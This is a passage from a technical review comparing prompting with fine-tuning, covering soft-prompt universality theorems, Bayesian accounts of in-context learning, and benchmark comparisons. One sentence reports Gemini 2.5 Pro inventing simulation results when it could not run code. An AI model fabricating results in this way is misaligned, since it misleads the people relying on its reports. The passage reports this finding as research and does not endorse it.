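Let W be the combined query and key matrix, W₁ its rows that multiply x, w₂ the row that multiplies the appended 1, and v the column of the value matrix that produces the output. The prompt vector has to satisfy

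W₁ pᵢ = xᵢ / h²

w₂ pᵢ = −‖xᵢ‖² / 2h² + β

vᵀ pᵢ = yᵢ

The query also attends to itself, which has no counterpart in kernel regression. Adding the number β to the scores of all prompt vectors makes the query's attention to itself negligible without changing the proportions of attention among the prompt vectors.

If x has d entries, these are d + 2 equations. The unknowns are the entries of pᵢ, which is as long as the model's vectors, so there are usually far more than d + 2 of them. A solution exists whenever the rows on the left are linearly independent, and random rows are independent with probability one.

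The examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), with h = 1 and a model whose vectors have three entries. The arbitrary weights are W₁ = (1, 0, 1), w₂ = (0, 1, 1) and v = (1, 1, 0). With β = 5, solving the equations gives p₁ = (−0.75, 2.75, 1.75) and p₂ = (1.5, 2.5, 0.5). For a query of 1, kernel regression predicts 2.755 and the prompted model gives 2.741. Raising β to 10 reduces the gap from 0.014 to 0.0001 but increases the length of p₁ from 3.3 to 7.5.

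The examples lie on y = 2x, so the right answer is 2, and kernel regression's prediction is still far from it. Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.5 lowers the prediction to 2.24. But a narrower bandwidth requires more examples, so that every query has some nearby, and longer prompt vectors, because the right-hand sides contain 1/h². For α = 1 and inputs on a surface of dimension D, the expected squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+D)) while the vectors' length grows as n^(2/(2+D)). In two dimensions, a prompt 100 times as long cuts the squared error by a factor of ten and uses vectors ten times as long. In 20 dimensions, the same improvement requires a prompt 100 billion times as long.

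A wider model can use shorter vectors, up to a point. If the layers that embed the input and read out the answer are also random, the query's attention to itself grows with the width. Compensating for this requires a larger β, which makes the vectors longer again.

In experiments on the surface of a sphere, the constructed prompts performed almost exactly like kernel regression. Training the weights without any prompt left the squared error near 1, however many examples there were, because one attention head that reads one token can compute only a linear function plus a constant. So on this tiny model, prompting reaches functions that fine-tuning can't. Hsu and Lai also tried to find the soft prompts by gradient descent, which worked when only the attention weights were random. When all the weights were random, it learned nothing useful, even though the equations show that good prompts exist.

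### One input token and the attention-ratio limit

A prefix can't change how one attention layer divides its remaining attention among the input's tokens. Hsu and Lai's theorem is consistent with this limit because its input is a single token, which gets all the remaining attention. The large β gives nearly all the attention to the prompt, so the output is close to an average of the prompt's values, weighted by the query's attention. Different queries attend to different prompt vectors, so this average can approximate almost any function of the query.

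The same is true of Petrov and colleagues' sphere result. Wang and colleagues' dataset isn't a counterexample either, because its two inputs share their last token and differ earlier, which is impossible with one-token inputs. In a longer input, the large β that makes Hsu and Lai's construction work would also take attention away from the earlier tokens, so the answer would depend almost entirely on the last token.

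Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that a prefix may change how a model processes individual tokens, while the pretrained attention patterns continue to move information between tokens. Prompting could then easily teach new tasks that need no new attention patterns.

### What each theorem covers

| Theorem | Prompt | What the prompt can produce | Weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Hard | Any computable function | Built by hand | A chain of thought of about t log t tokens |
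| Petrov and colleagues | Trained prefix | Any continuous function on a sphere, and on sequences with more layers | Built by hand | Possibly astronomical prefix length |
| Nakada and colleagues | Soft | Any ReLU network of a given width | Built by hand | Two vectors per unit of rank in each layer |
| Hsu and Lai | Soft | Any Hölder function of one vector | Random | Many long vectors |

Only Qiu and colleagues work with ordinary tokens, and none of the theorems covers a model pretrained on text. A 2025 survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, lists the use of prompts to approximate discrete functions as unexplored. Qiu and colleagues do study discrete functions, but their transformer computes them exactly, step by step.

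Hsu and Lai's result comes closest to applying to a given model, because anyone could check their condition on an existing attention layer. They leave open whether the result still holds once a real model's feed-forward layers, skip connections and normalization are included. Normalization looks like a particular obstacle, because the construction depends on the length of the prompt vectors. A random network also has no knowledge to elicit. The prompt contains all the information about the target function, at one vector per example, so the theorem is about storing a function in the prompt rather than eliciting what a model has learned.

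### From some transformer to the given one

Sharma does make a claim about any given pretrained model. The argument has four steps:

1. A fine-tuned model computes a computable function.
2. Transformers with unlimited resources are Turing-complete, so the pretrained model can simulate any Turing machine.
3. In-context learning infers a task from examples, so a prompt with N fine-tuning examples brings the pretrained model close to the fine-tuned one, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/√N.
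4. With enough examples, the two models' output distributions therefore differ by at most any chosen ε.

The first step is correct, though Sharma proves it only for the model's most likely answer. The second step applies a result about some transformers to the one at hand. In Sharma's proof, the feed-forward layers encode the rules of the Turing machine, but pretraining has already fixed those layers' weights. A transformer whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every prompt, however long, so the architecture alone isn't enough. Qiu and colleagues put the Turing machine's rules in the prompt instead, but only their own transformer is known to follow them.

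The second step wouldn't support the third in any case, because Sharma's prompt contains examples, not a program. The argument therefore depends entirely on the third step.

Sharma's theorems about dataset size bound the total difference by ε + η, where η is the error of in-context learning. Sharma assumes that η is small but notes that it depends on the model's capacity and the order of the examples. The main theorem bounds the difference by ε alone. This follows from the other results only if η can be made arbitrarily small, and the proof does not show that it can be.

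One of Sharma's calculations shows how much η hides. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 different contexts, matching the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities to within 0.1 takes about 4.6 billion samples. Sharma proves that someone who counted the tokens in these samples could estimate the probabilities that well, then assumes that the pretrained model would reproduce the counts if given the samples in its prompt. The samples must also come from the fine-tuned model, so one would need that model before writing the prompt that replaces it.

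For limited context windows, Sharma proposes selecting examples similar to each input, about 500 for an error of 0.1 in a simple classification task. The bound for this method still includes η. The method may work well in practice, but its prompt varies with the input, so it doesn't count as reach.

A better second step would be the testable claim that a particular model reliably executes programs written in its prompt. Such a model could be prompted to compute any function whose program and chain of thought fit in the context window. It would have to be extremely reliable, because a model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time completes 10,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The developer would also have to write a program for the fine-tuned behavior, which is hard to do without fine-tuning the model first.

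### Frozen weights and new functions

These theorems show that frozen weights alone don't prevent a prompt from making a transformer compute something new. Hsu and Lai's transformer learned nothing before it received its prompt, yet it can approximate any function in a very broad class. A proof that prompting can't produce some behavior therefore has to use something more specific, such as a limit on the prompt's length or precision, or a property of the particular model's weights.

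Petrov and colleagues leave open which functions a particular pretrained model can compute when only its prompt changes. They describe this question as considerably harder to settle than their own result, because it requires showing what no prefix can do. They also warn that if a prompt can produce any behavior, it may be impossible to prevent a model from showing undesirable ones. But their proof depends on attention matrices of a specific form, and they say it is unclear whether the risk extends to real models.

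## Prompting as Bayesian conditioning, and tasks outside the training mixture

Genewein and colleagues look for the limits of prompting in a model's training data instead of its weights. If pretraining teaches a model to predict sequences from many tasks, a prompt acts as evidence about which of those tasks the current sequence comes from. Enough evidence can single out one task, but it usually can't produce a mixture of several tasks, and it can't add a task that pretraining left out.

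### Why prediction leads to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Chance picks a task τ with probability P(τ), and the task then generates the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on. The model sees the tokens but not the task. The best possible prediction of the next token is then

ξ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = Σ_τ P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁, τ) · P(τ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

This is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability. That posterior is proportional to the prior P(τ) times the probability of the tokens so far under that task.

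Ordinary training pushes a model toward ξ. The training loss is the average of −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model gives to a sequence x. It exceeds the loss of ξ by the average of log(ξ(x)/π(x)). This average is never negative and is zero only if π and ξ are the same. A large enough network with enough training should therefore predict almost exactly as ξ does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortized inference, because the model works out the rule once, during training, and reuses it for every later prompt.

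*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applied this idea to language models, using an artificial pretraining set in which each task was a random process with hidden states. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer was trained on an equal mixture of two families of problems, and its predictions almost exactly matched the exact mixture prediction. The Bayesian account specifies what the model predicts but not how the network computes it, so it is compatible with gradient descent, Newton's method or any other algorithm.

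Genewein and colleagues use coins as tasks. A coin's bias is its probability of heads, and in pretraining every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After h heads and t tails, the mixture predicts heads with probability

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

### When a prompt is enough

The positive result requires the target to be a single task with positive weight in pretraining. Some sequence of ordinary tokens then brings the ideal predictor arbitrarily close to the target, because data typical of the target moves nearly all the posterior weight onto it.

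Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier flips. After a prefix of one head and four tails, the model predicts heads with probability 0.29, and one more head raises this to 0.38. After a prefix of 200 heads and 800 tails, the prediction is 0.201, and one more head leaves it at 0.201. A long prompt therefore brings the prediction close to the right value and stops later flips from moving it away.

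The less weight the target task had in pretraining, the longer the prompt has to be. Suppose the odds against the target are a billion to one, and each example is twice as likely under the target as under its rivals. Thirty examples make the odds about even, and ten more make them about a thousand to one in the target's favor. If the odds against the target are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, it takes a thousand such examples to make them even. Many-shot prompting can therefore reach tasks that were extremely rare in pretraining, but no number of examples can raise a weight of exactly zero.

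### Two coins instead of one

Now suppose the target is a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the same coin is used for the whole sequence. The ideal predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5. One head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the 0.2 coin, so the prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads, the 0.2 coin has almost no weight left, and the prediction stays near 0.8 from then on.

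| Heads in a row | Target | No prefix | Prefix of 1 head, 1 tail | Prefix of 2 heads, 2 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.813 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.972 |

A prefix for this target needs equal numbers of heads and tails to keep the first prediction at 0.5. But every added pair concentrates the posterior around one half, so the next flip changes the prediction less. After one head, the prediction without a prefix is already slightly too low, and both prefixes lower it further. After ten heads, the prediction without a prefix is too high, and the longer prefix nearly corrects it. No prefix fixes both errors, and after any prefix, enough heads in a row push the prediction toward 1.

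The uniform prior and the likelihood of the flips are both log-concave, meaning their logarithms never curve upward. The posterior is proportional to their product, which is also log-concave and so has a single peak. It therefore can't match the target, which needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, with nothing in between.

On typical sequences, the model without a prefix differs from the target mostly in how quickly it learns the coin's bias. After eight heads and two tails, the model gives heads a probability of 0.75, while the target gives 0.80. After 80 heads and 20 tails, the model has reached 0.794. It eventually learns the bias, but a prefix can't restrict it in advance to the two possible biases.

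Other pretraining mixtures give different results. If pretraining contained only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave each with half the weight. A surprising prompt can even spread the weight more evenly. Suppose 1% of the training coins always land tails and the rest are fair. Seven tails in a row then raise the weight of the rare coin from 1% to 56%. Genewein and colleagues regard such cases as somewhat artificial, since typical data narrows the posterior on average.

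A more important exception occurs when the mixture is itself one of the pretraining tasks. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor that reads its prefix as a program and uses the program's output as its new prior, so a short prefix can produce any mixture of coins that a program can compute. They call this construction artificial as well, but *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes a more natural version. It trains a transformer on tasks from many priors and puts several datasets from the same prior into one context, so the earlier datasets convey the prior for the last one. A model trained this way could in principle learn from a few separate sequences that every coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8.

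### Tasks that pretraining left out

The second negative case is a target that has no weight in pretraining and also requires behavior unlike that of any pretraining task. A coin with a bias of exactly 0.2 may never have come up among the random training coins, but it doesn't meet the second condition, because coins with nearly the same bias did come up.

A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is outside the training mixture. The mixture over coins uses only the number of heads and tails, not their order, so after 500 alternating pairs it still predicts heads with probability 0.5, even though the pattern determines the next flip. Another 500 pairs would not change this prediction. Fine-tuning can change how the network processes the sequence so that its predictions depend on the order.

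### Tests on small networks

Genewein and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) on 100-flip sequences from random coins. They then adapted the networks to the single coin of bias 0.2 and to the two-coin mixture, using 50-flip sequences, and tested them on sequences of up to 200 flips. They measured the excess log loss compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias.

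Four methods changed only a prefix, usually of length six. One searched all 64 possible sequences of heads and tails. The other three trained real-valued vectors: blends of the two tokens, arbitrary vectors in place of the tokens, and soft prompts, which are inserted after the input layer and have 128 numbers per position. Five methods changed weights. Four of them trained the input layer, the output layer, both, or the whole network, and the fifth was LoRA, which was used only on the transformer.

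On the single coin, soft prompts reached the best possible score on both networks, but the other prefix methods did not. Most of the weight methods, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, also did very well. The formula predicts the shortfall for hard prefixes. After a prefix of six flips, the ideal predictor's first guess can be 0.125 or 0.25 but not 0.2, and later flips still change it.

On the two-coin mixture, no prefix method reached the optimal score on either network. Soft prompts helped but fell short, and extending the trained prefixes to 25 vectors made little difference. Full fine-tuning reached the optimal score on both networks, and LoRA reached it on the transformer.

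The proof about single peaks covers only prefixes made of heads and tails. It doesn't cover soft prompts, which can make suitably built transformers compute almost anything. Their failure here is therefore an experimental result about these networks, and a better search might still find a soft prompt that works. Genewein and colleagues also tried untrained networks, which have no pretraining mixture. A six-vector soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the best score on the two-coin mixture, though its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips. Conditioning on evidence can't explain that result, so soft prompts must also work by exploiting the network's internal machinery.

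### What counts as new to a language model

It is easy to check whether the pretraining mixture includes a task when the tasks are coins, but much harder for a language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its pretraining text. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what is substantially new at that scale.

Even in small experiments, transformers can sometimes learn a task from a prompt when that task had no weight in pretraining. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on a fixed number of regression tasks and tested them on others. With up to about 64 training tasks, a transformer closely matched the Bayesian predictor for its training set and couldn't solve new tasks. Beyond roughly 2,900, it could solve them and behaved like a transformer trained on an unlimited supply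 of tasks. An exactly Bayesian predictor would still have treated new data as coming from one of the training tasks. The transformer succeeded because it departed from that predictor, apparently by treating its training tasks as samples from a wider family.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) also found that diverse pretraining lets transformers handle unseen tasks. It reports that some transformers generalize to many tasks early in pretraining but later lose this ability, so more training doesn't always increase the number of tasks a prompt can elicit.

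The new tasks in these experiments still resembled the training tasks, as do many tasks that seem new for a language model. The entries in Mazzawi and colleagues' invented dictionaries were new to Gemma, but looking something up in a list is a familiar task. Petrov and colleagues' small transformer, by contrast, had no familiar procedure for the counting task on which prefix-tuning failed.

If the pretraining mixture includes general procedures such as following a program, very few tasks may be outside it. The extreme case is the Solomonoff mixture, a theoretical predictor that gives some weight to every computable distribution. No computable task is new to this predictor, so what matters is how much evidence the prompt must provide to bring the task out. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can bring the predictor close to any computable target, but the prompt may have to be very long,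 and its length grows with the required accuracy. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

This flexibility also makes the account harder to test, because one can always explain a prompt's success by saying the task was in the mixture and its failure by saying the task was missing. *Position* (2026) notes that the single Bayesian target for pretrained language models is often unclear. Skills that a developer has deliberately locked add another difficulty, since the model has them but ordinary examples may not bring them out. The account therefore makes firm predictions only where researchers know the pretraining mixture.

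### Whether an instruction can name a mixture

A language model has one advantage over the coin networks, because its prompt can state that the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Its pretraining text contains many such descriptions, often followed by correct reasoning about them, so the mixture could count as a single familiar task.

Recent models can do the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models the prior probabilities of eight invented protein classes and the probabilities of various test results for each class. The models had to write down updated probabilities after each experiment. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested made large errors. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B was nearly exact and identified the right class as well as an ideal Bayesian predictor. When the probabilities had no exact formula, Gemini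 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could only reason, but came close to the right answer once it could run code.

A model that can state the right distribution may still fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to pick option A with 70% probability and option B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it for the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Eight prompts, including worked examples and step-by-step algorithms, left the average total variation distance from the target between 0.43 and 0.52.

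Newer models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, to inspect one of four servers with equal probability, in 1,024 separate calls. Each model's least-inspected server got between 0.1% and 3.4% of the inspections instead of 25%. Frontier models could, however, convert a random number in the prompt into a draw from a simple target distribution. They could interpret the instruction but lacked a reliable source of randomness. A fixed prompt could therefore work if every input came with a fresh random number, but the fine-tuned model may not need one.

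Under the definition of reach, these two abilities count as different fine-tuned behaviors. An instruction can probably get a model to write "0.68" after one head, but the prompts tested so far don't come close to making it answer "heads" in 68% of calls.

Part of the problem comes from earlier fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions before they release it, and Jang and colleagues found that this makes sampling worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the target was 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.54 after it. When they held the prompt fixed and added the weight change from instruction tuning back in steps, the error grew with each step. So the released model may be harder to prompt into a mixture than the model before instruction tuning.

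Further fine-tuning can partly fix this. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to sample from distributions named in the prompt. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of answering "heads" fell from 68% to 4%. On types of distribution absent from its training, fine-tuning removed 36% of the error. The best method without training, which used the right answer to choose a temperature for each target, removed 19%. Changing the weights clearly did more here than the prompts the researchers tried, although a 1.5-billion-weight model may be unusually hard to prompt.

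Examples can also convey a mixture of tasks, but only roughly. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) tested prompts that each contained 20 examples of each of four tasks, such as addition with answers in numerals, English, French or Spanish. GPT-3.5 and two open models gave noticeable probability to at least two of the tasks, but didn't divide it equally, even though each task had the same number of examples.

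### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

The positive condition assumes that evidence in the prompt keeps accumulating. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open models with up to about 12 billion weights. All of them were initially biased toward heads. A sentence stating the coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. A list of actual flips moved their predictions toward the correct distribution, but Llama-3.1-8B still hadn't fully reached it after 100 flips.

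The models' predictions fit Bayes' rule better when older flips counted for less. In the fitted rule, each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ, which was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. The total weight of the evidence therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), or about eight flips, however long the prompt is. If a model following this rule had settled on a 0.20 probability of heads, a single head would raise it to 0.30, so no prefix could make the model keep behaving like a coin with a fixed bias. However, the rule was fitted to sequences in which the bias changed halfway through, which may encourage a model to discount old evidence. The fit doesn't establish that the same limit applies to long prompts about a stable task.

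In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often pushed their predictions too far toward 0 or 1. More evidence and a bigger model therefore don't guarantee that predictions will match the ideal posterior.

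*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. A model is given a series of coin flips and continues it with flips it generates. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should stay the same on average. After 50 real flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old. But the sensitivity to example order that Shen and colleagues measured is a similar departure from Bayesian prediction, because a Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as independent draws from one task would ignore their order.

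Fine-tuning can change how a model updates on evidence, as well as its prior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied a task in which a model learns a user's preferences from earlier choices and recommends one of three flights. Gemma-2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. It agreed 69% of the time after fine-tuning on the flights users really chose, and 84% of the time after fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. In the Bayesian account, pretraining fixes the update rule and a prompt supplies evidence to it, so more evidence can't repair a faulty rule. An instruction to reason step by step might still compensate for the faulty rule, as it did for the protein classes, but this comparison doesn't test that.

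## Accuracy when the same examples are put in context or trained on

Researchers have often compared the accuracy of putting labeled examples in the prompt with that of fine-tuning on the same examples, and have reached opposite conclusions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement to unequal conditions. In better-matched tests, fine-tuning is usually more accurate when there are enough examples, and prompting can match or beat it when there are few.

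### What a fair comparison needs

Prompting and fine-tuning should start from the same pretrained model, use the same examples, and run at their best settings. These include the learning rate and number of epochs (passes over the data) for fine-tuning, and the order and format of the examples for prompting. The score should also measure the same thing for both methods. Compute is harder to equalize, because fine-tuning uses most of its compute during training, while a long prompt adds compute to every query. A comparison should therefore at least report how much compute each method used.

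Breaking one of these conditions can reverse the result. Ghosh and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned for one epoch, and Awadalla and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned for two to five, both found prompting better. In Ghosh and colleagues' own experiments, the median epoch at which fine-tuned models performed best was 7.5 for Llama-2 and 37 for Llama-3, so stopping after a few epochs can leave a model well short of its best performance. Some studies that found fine-tuning better were biased in its favor, because they compared models of different sizes or gave the two methods different numbers of examples. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison, using the same 16 examples for both methods, and found fine-tuning generally better.

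Fine-tuning can appear to teach a model almost nothing if it is tested only at a low learning rate. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, trained Qwen3-8B to read a description of a steel building frame and find the floor that deforms most under load. When the model was right on 66.0% of a set of hard test frames, they trained it further on new examples, using the same number of steps at each of three learning rates. Accuracy ended at 66.7% with a rate of 10⁻⁶, 76.0% with 10⁻⁵ and 68.7% with 10⁻⁴.

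Skianis and Likas did tune their fine-tuning runs. Trained on the same 16 examples per task that gave the prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B its average of 89.3%, the model averaged 87.9% with LoRA and 86.5% with full fine-tuning. These similar averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 93.6% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 97.0% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
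| Put a verb in the past tense | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Translate English to French | 86.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| Double a number | 80.6% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Add seven to a number | 83.9% | 67.4% | 81.7% |

The low score for adding seven is partly due to chance, since full fine-tuning's score on that task varied by about 20 points depending on which examples were sampled. Prompting also had a slight disadvantage throughout, because Skianis and Likas used 30 more labeled items to choose the fine-tuning settings.

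The fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of the test items. When the prompted model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time. So this prompt didn't reproduce the fine-tuned models' behavior, even though the prompted model was about as accurate.

### Learning an invented language

Real datasets make it hard to know what a model has already learned from pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inventing formal languages, sets of strings that follow a grammar. In one of them, the lowest level of the grammar has three symbols, each of which turns into one of two digit sequences with equal probability:

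A → 31 or 123

B → 65 or 645

C → 987 or 87

Higher levels determine the order of these symbols. For example, one rule produces either B A C or A B C, so 65 31 87 is a valid piece of a string. A whole string is about 50 tokens long. The prompt contains only example strings and the separators between them. It has no instructions, so a model can't do badly by misreading the task.

They tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning. Each model got between 1 and 1,024 example strings, though for prompting the context window limited how many would fit. They fine-tuned all the weights for 50 epochs and kept the best epoch. To mirror those epochs, they repeated the examples in the prompt up to 16 times and again kept the best result, but repetition made prompting worse.

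Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the model could tell valid strings from invalid ones, which they made by changing, adding or deleting one token. They compared the model's loss (the average negative log-probability per token) on the two kinds of string. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two valid strings have losses of 0.5 and 0.7, and two invalid strings have losses of 0.6 and 0.9. The valid string has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

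The losses of the two methods seem directly comparable when the underlying model is the same, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that they aren't, because both the weights and the input differ. Both methods assign probabilities to the same test strings, and the average loss on whole strings shows how far those probabilities are from the true ones. In that respect the loss is closer than the AUC to the definition of reach, since a model could rank every valid string above every invalid one and still get the probabilities wrong. But the AUC shows that the loss also falls on nearly valid strings as the model sees more examples, which the loss on valid strings alone can't show.

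Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model's AUC above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more between models. With up to 32 strings, the most that fit in every model's context window, the average AUC ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. When prompted, Llama-2-7B beat the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7B Mistral model beat the 12B one.

Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than prompting on most models when both used the same number of strings, and that its lead grew with more strings. Prompting came close on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. A longer context probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,536 strings, about 77,000 tokens, which is well within their 128,000-token windows. The loss on new strings fell until it was about the same as the loss on strings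 already in the prompt, which left little to gain from more examples. Both losses then rose near the limit.

Chlon and Huang found a similar gap on ordinary text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They compared keeping passages in the context with fine-tuning on them as they arrived. On held-out passages, fine-tuning was better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so the fine-tuned model typically gave the correct next token 1.3 to 1.5 times the probability that the prompted model did. All the text fit in the context window, so the prompted model had the same information but used it less effectively.

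The accuracy of prompting also depended on which tokens Ghosh and colleagues used to write the language. They kept the grammar the same and replaced the digits with Latin letters, or with tokens that the model had barely seen in pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B did about equally well in all three cases when fine-tuned, but when prompted it did worst with the rare tokens. Full fine-tuning can change the vectors that the model learned for those tokens in pretraining, but prompting can't.

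Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the test language differed from the training language. Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar (the first change turned 123 into 132). The two methods did about equally well on the new languages, and did well only on the closest. The experiment tests small changes in grammar, not whether models can reverse learned facts or make deductions from them. The result may also be specific to formal languages. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better on both the kinds of text used in training and other kinds. Ghosh and colleagues question this comparison because MNLI may have been in some models' pretraining data and its categories of text are not clearly distinct.

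They also measured whether the two methods assigned high probability to the same strings. The correlation between the methods' losses was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Under Sharma's theorem, the prompted and fine-tuned models should get closer with more examples, so the falling correlation counts against applying the theorem to real models. This evidence is weak, though, because the correlation can also fall when both models have learned the language well and their losses vary less.

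The learning rates were fixed for each model family, so better rates might have made fine-tuning more accurate. Fine-tuning would still lead on the training language, but the two methods might no longer tie on related languages.

### Thousands of real examples

When a test uses an invented language, the model has little relevant knowledge from pretraining. On real tasks, a few examples in the prompt may be enough to show the model what the developer wants, because pretraining already covered the words and the subject.

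That knowledge can also interfere, for example when a dataset labels bad reviews "positive". Ghosh and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models are better at following flipped labels like these.

Agarwal and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of many-shot prompting on Gemini 1.5, a Google model with a very long context window. Many-shot prompting outperformed short prompts in classification and text generation. At the same time, Bertsch and colleagues used smaller open models to compare long prompts directly with fine-tuning on five classification datasets, including the bank messages. For a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points.

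When examples were scarce, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never overtook the long prompt, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning overtook the long prompt on most datasets, but only with several thousand examples. On Clinic-150, where the model sorts requests to an assistant into 151 kinds, neither form of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. The study's results are mixed, although Ghosh and colleagues list it among those that favor prompting.

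The comparison wasn't perfectly matched. To choose when to stop fine-tuning, Bertsch and colleagues checked accuracy on the test set after each of 30 epochs and kept the best result. This favors fine-tuning, so the advantage of prompting with few examples is probably real. But they tuned the other settings only on the bank messages, so better ones may exist for the other datasets. The models also differed slightly, because the original Llama-2-7B has room for only about 100 to 160 examples. The longer prompts needed versions with further training on long texts, while the fine-tuning started from the original.

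Another experiment suggests why prompting does well early on. Bertsch and colleagues divided the prompt into blocks of examples and let each example attend only to a few nearby blocks and the first block, while the new input could still attend to everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model kept 95% of its accuracy on the bank messages. The model therefore probably looks up examples that resemble the new message and copies their label, much as in kernel smoothing, rather than working out a rule by comparing hundreds of examples with each other. A lookup can work as soon as the prompt contains one similar example. Fine-tuning has to learn the boundaries between categories, which takes more data, but it can keep improving after the context window is full.

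If the model mostly looks up similar examples, choosing them separately for each message should improve accuracy. It does, but less as prompts get longer. On the bank messages, the advantage over random selection fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 points with 1,500. Reach requires a single fixed prompt, and at that length a fixed prompt comes within a few points of one tailored to each message.

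Longer prompts also reduce the sensitivity to example order that Shen and colleagues had measured with eight examples. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. But when they grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label, accuracy dropped by 25.7 points, so a prompt with the whole training set can do badly only because of the order of its examples.

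### Training a model to read long prompts

*You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines fine-tuning with in-context examples. The researchers fill Mistral 7B's context window with examples of one task and use LoRA to train the model to predict each answer from the examples before it. They repeat this for many tasks. The weights then stay fixed, and the model learns each new task from a long prompt. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tune a separate model on each test task.

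| Test | Original model, prompted | After the one-time training, prompted | Fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (Clinic-150) | 90.8% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Bank messages | 55.8% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 78.9% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Question answering | 80.1% | 84.5% | 85.2% |

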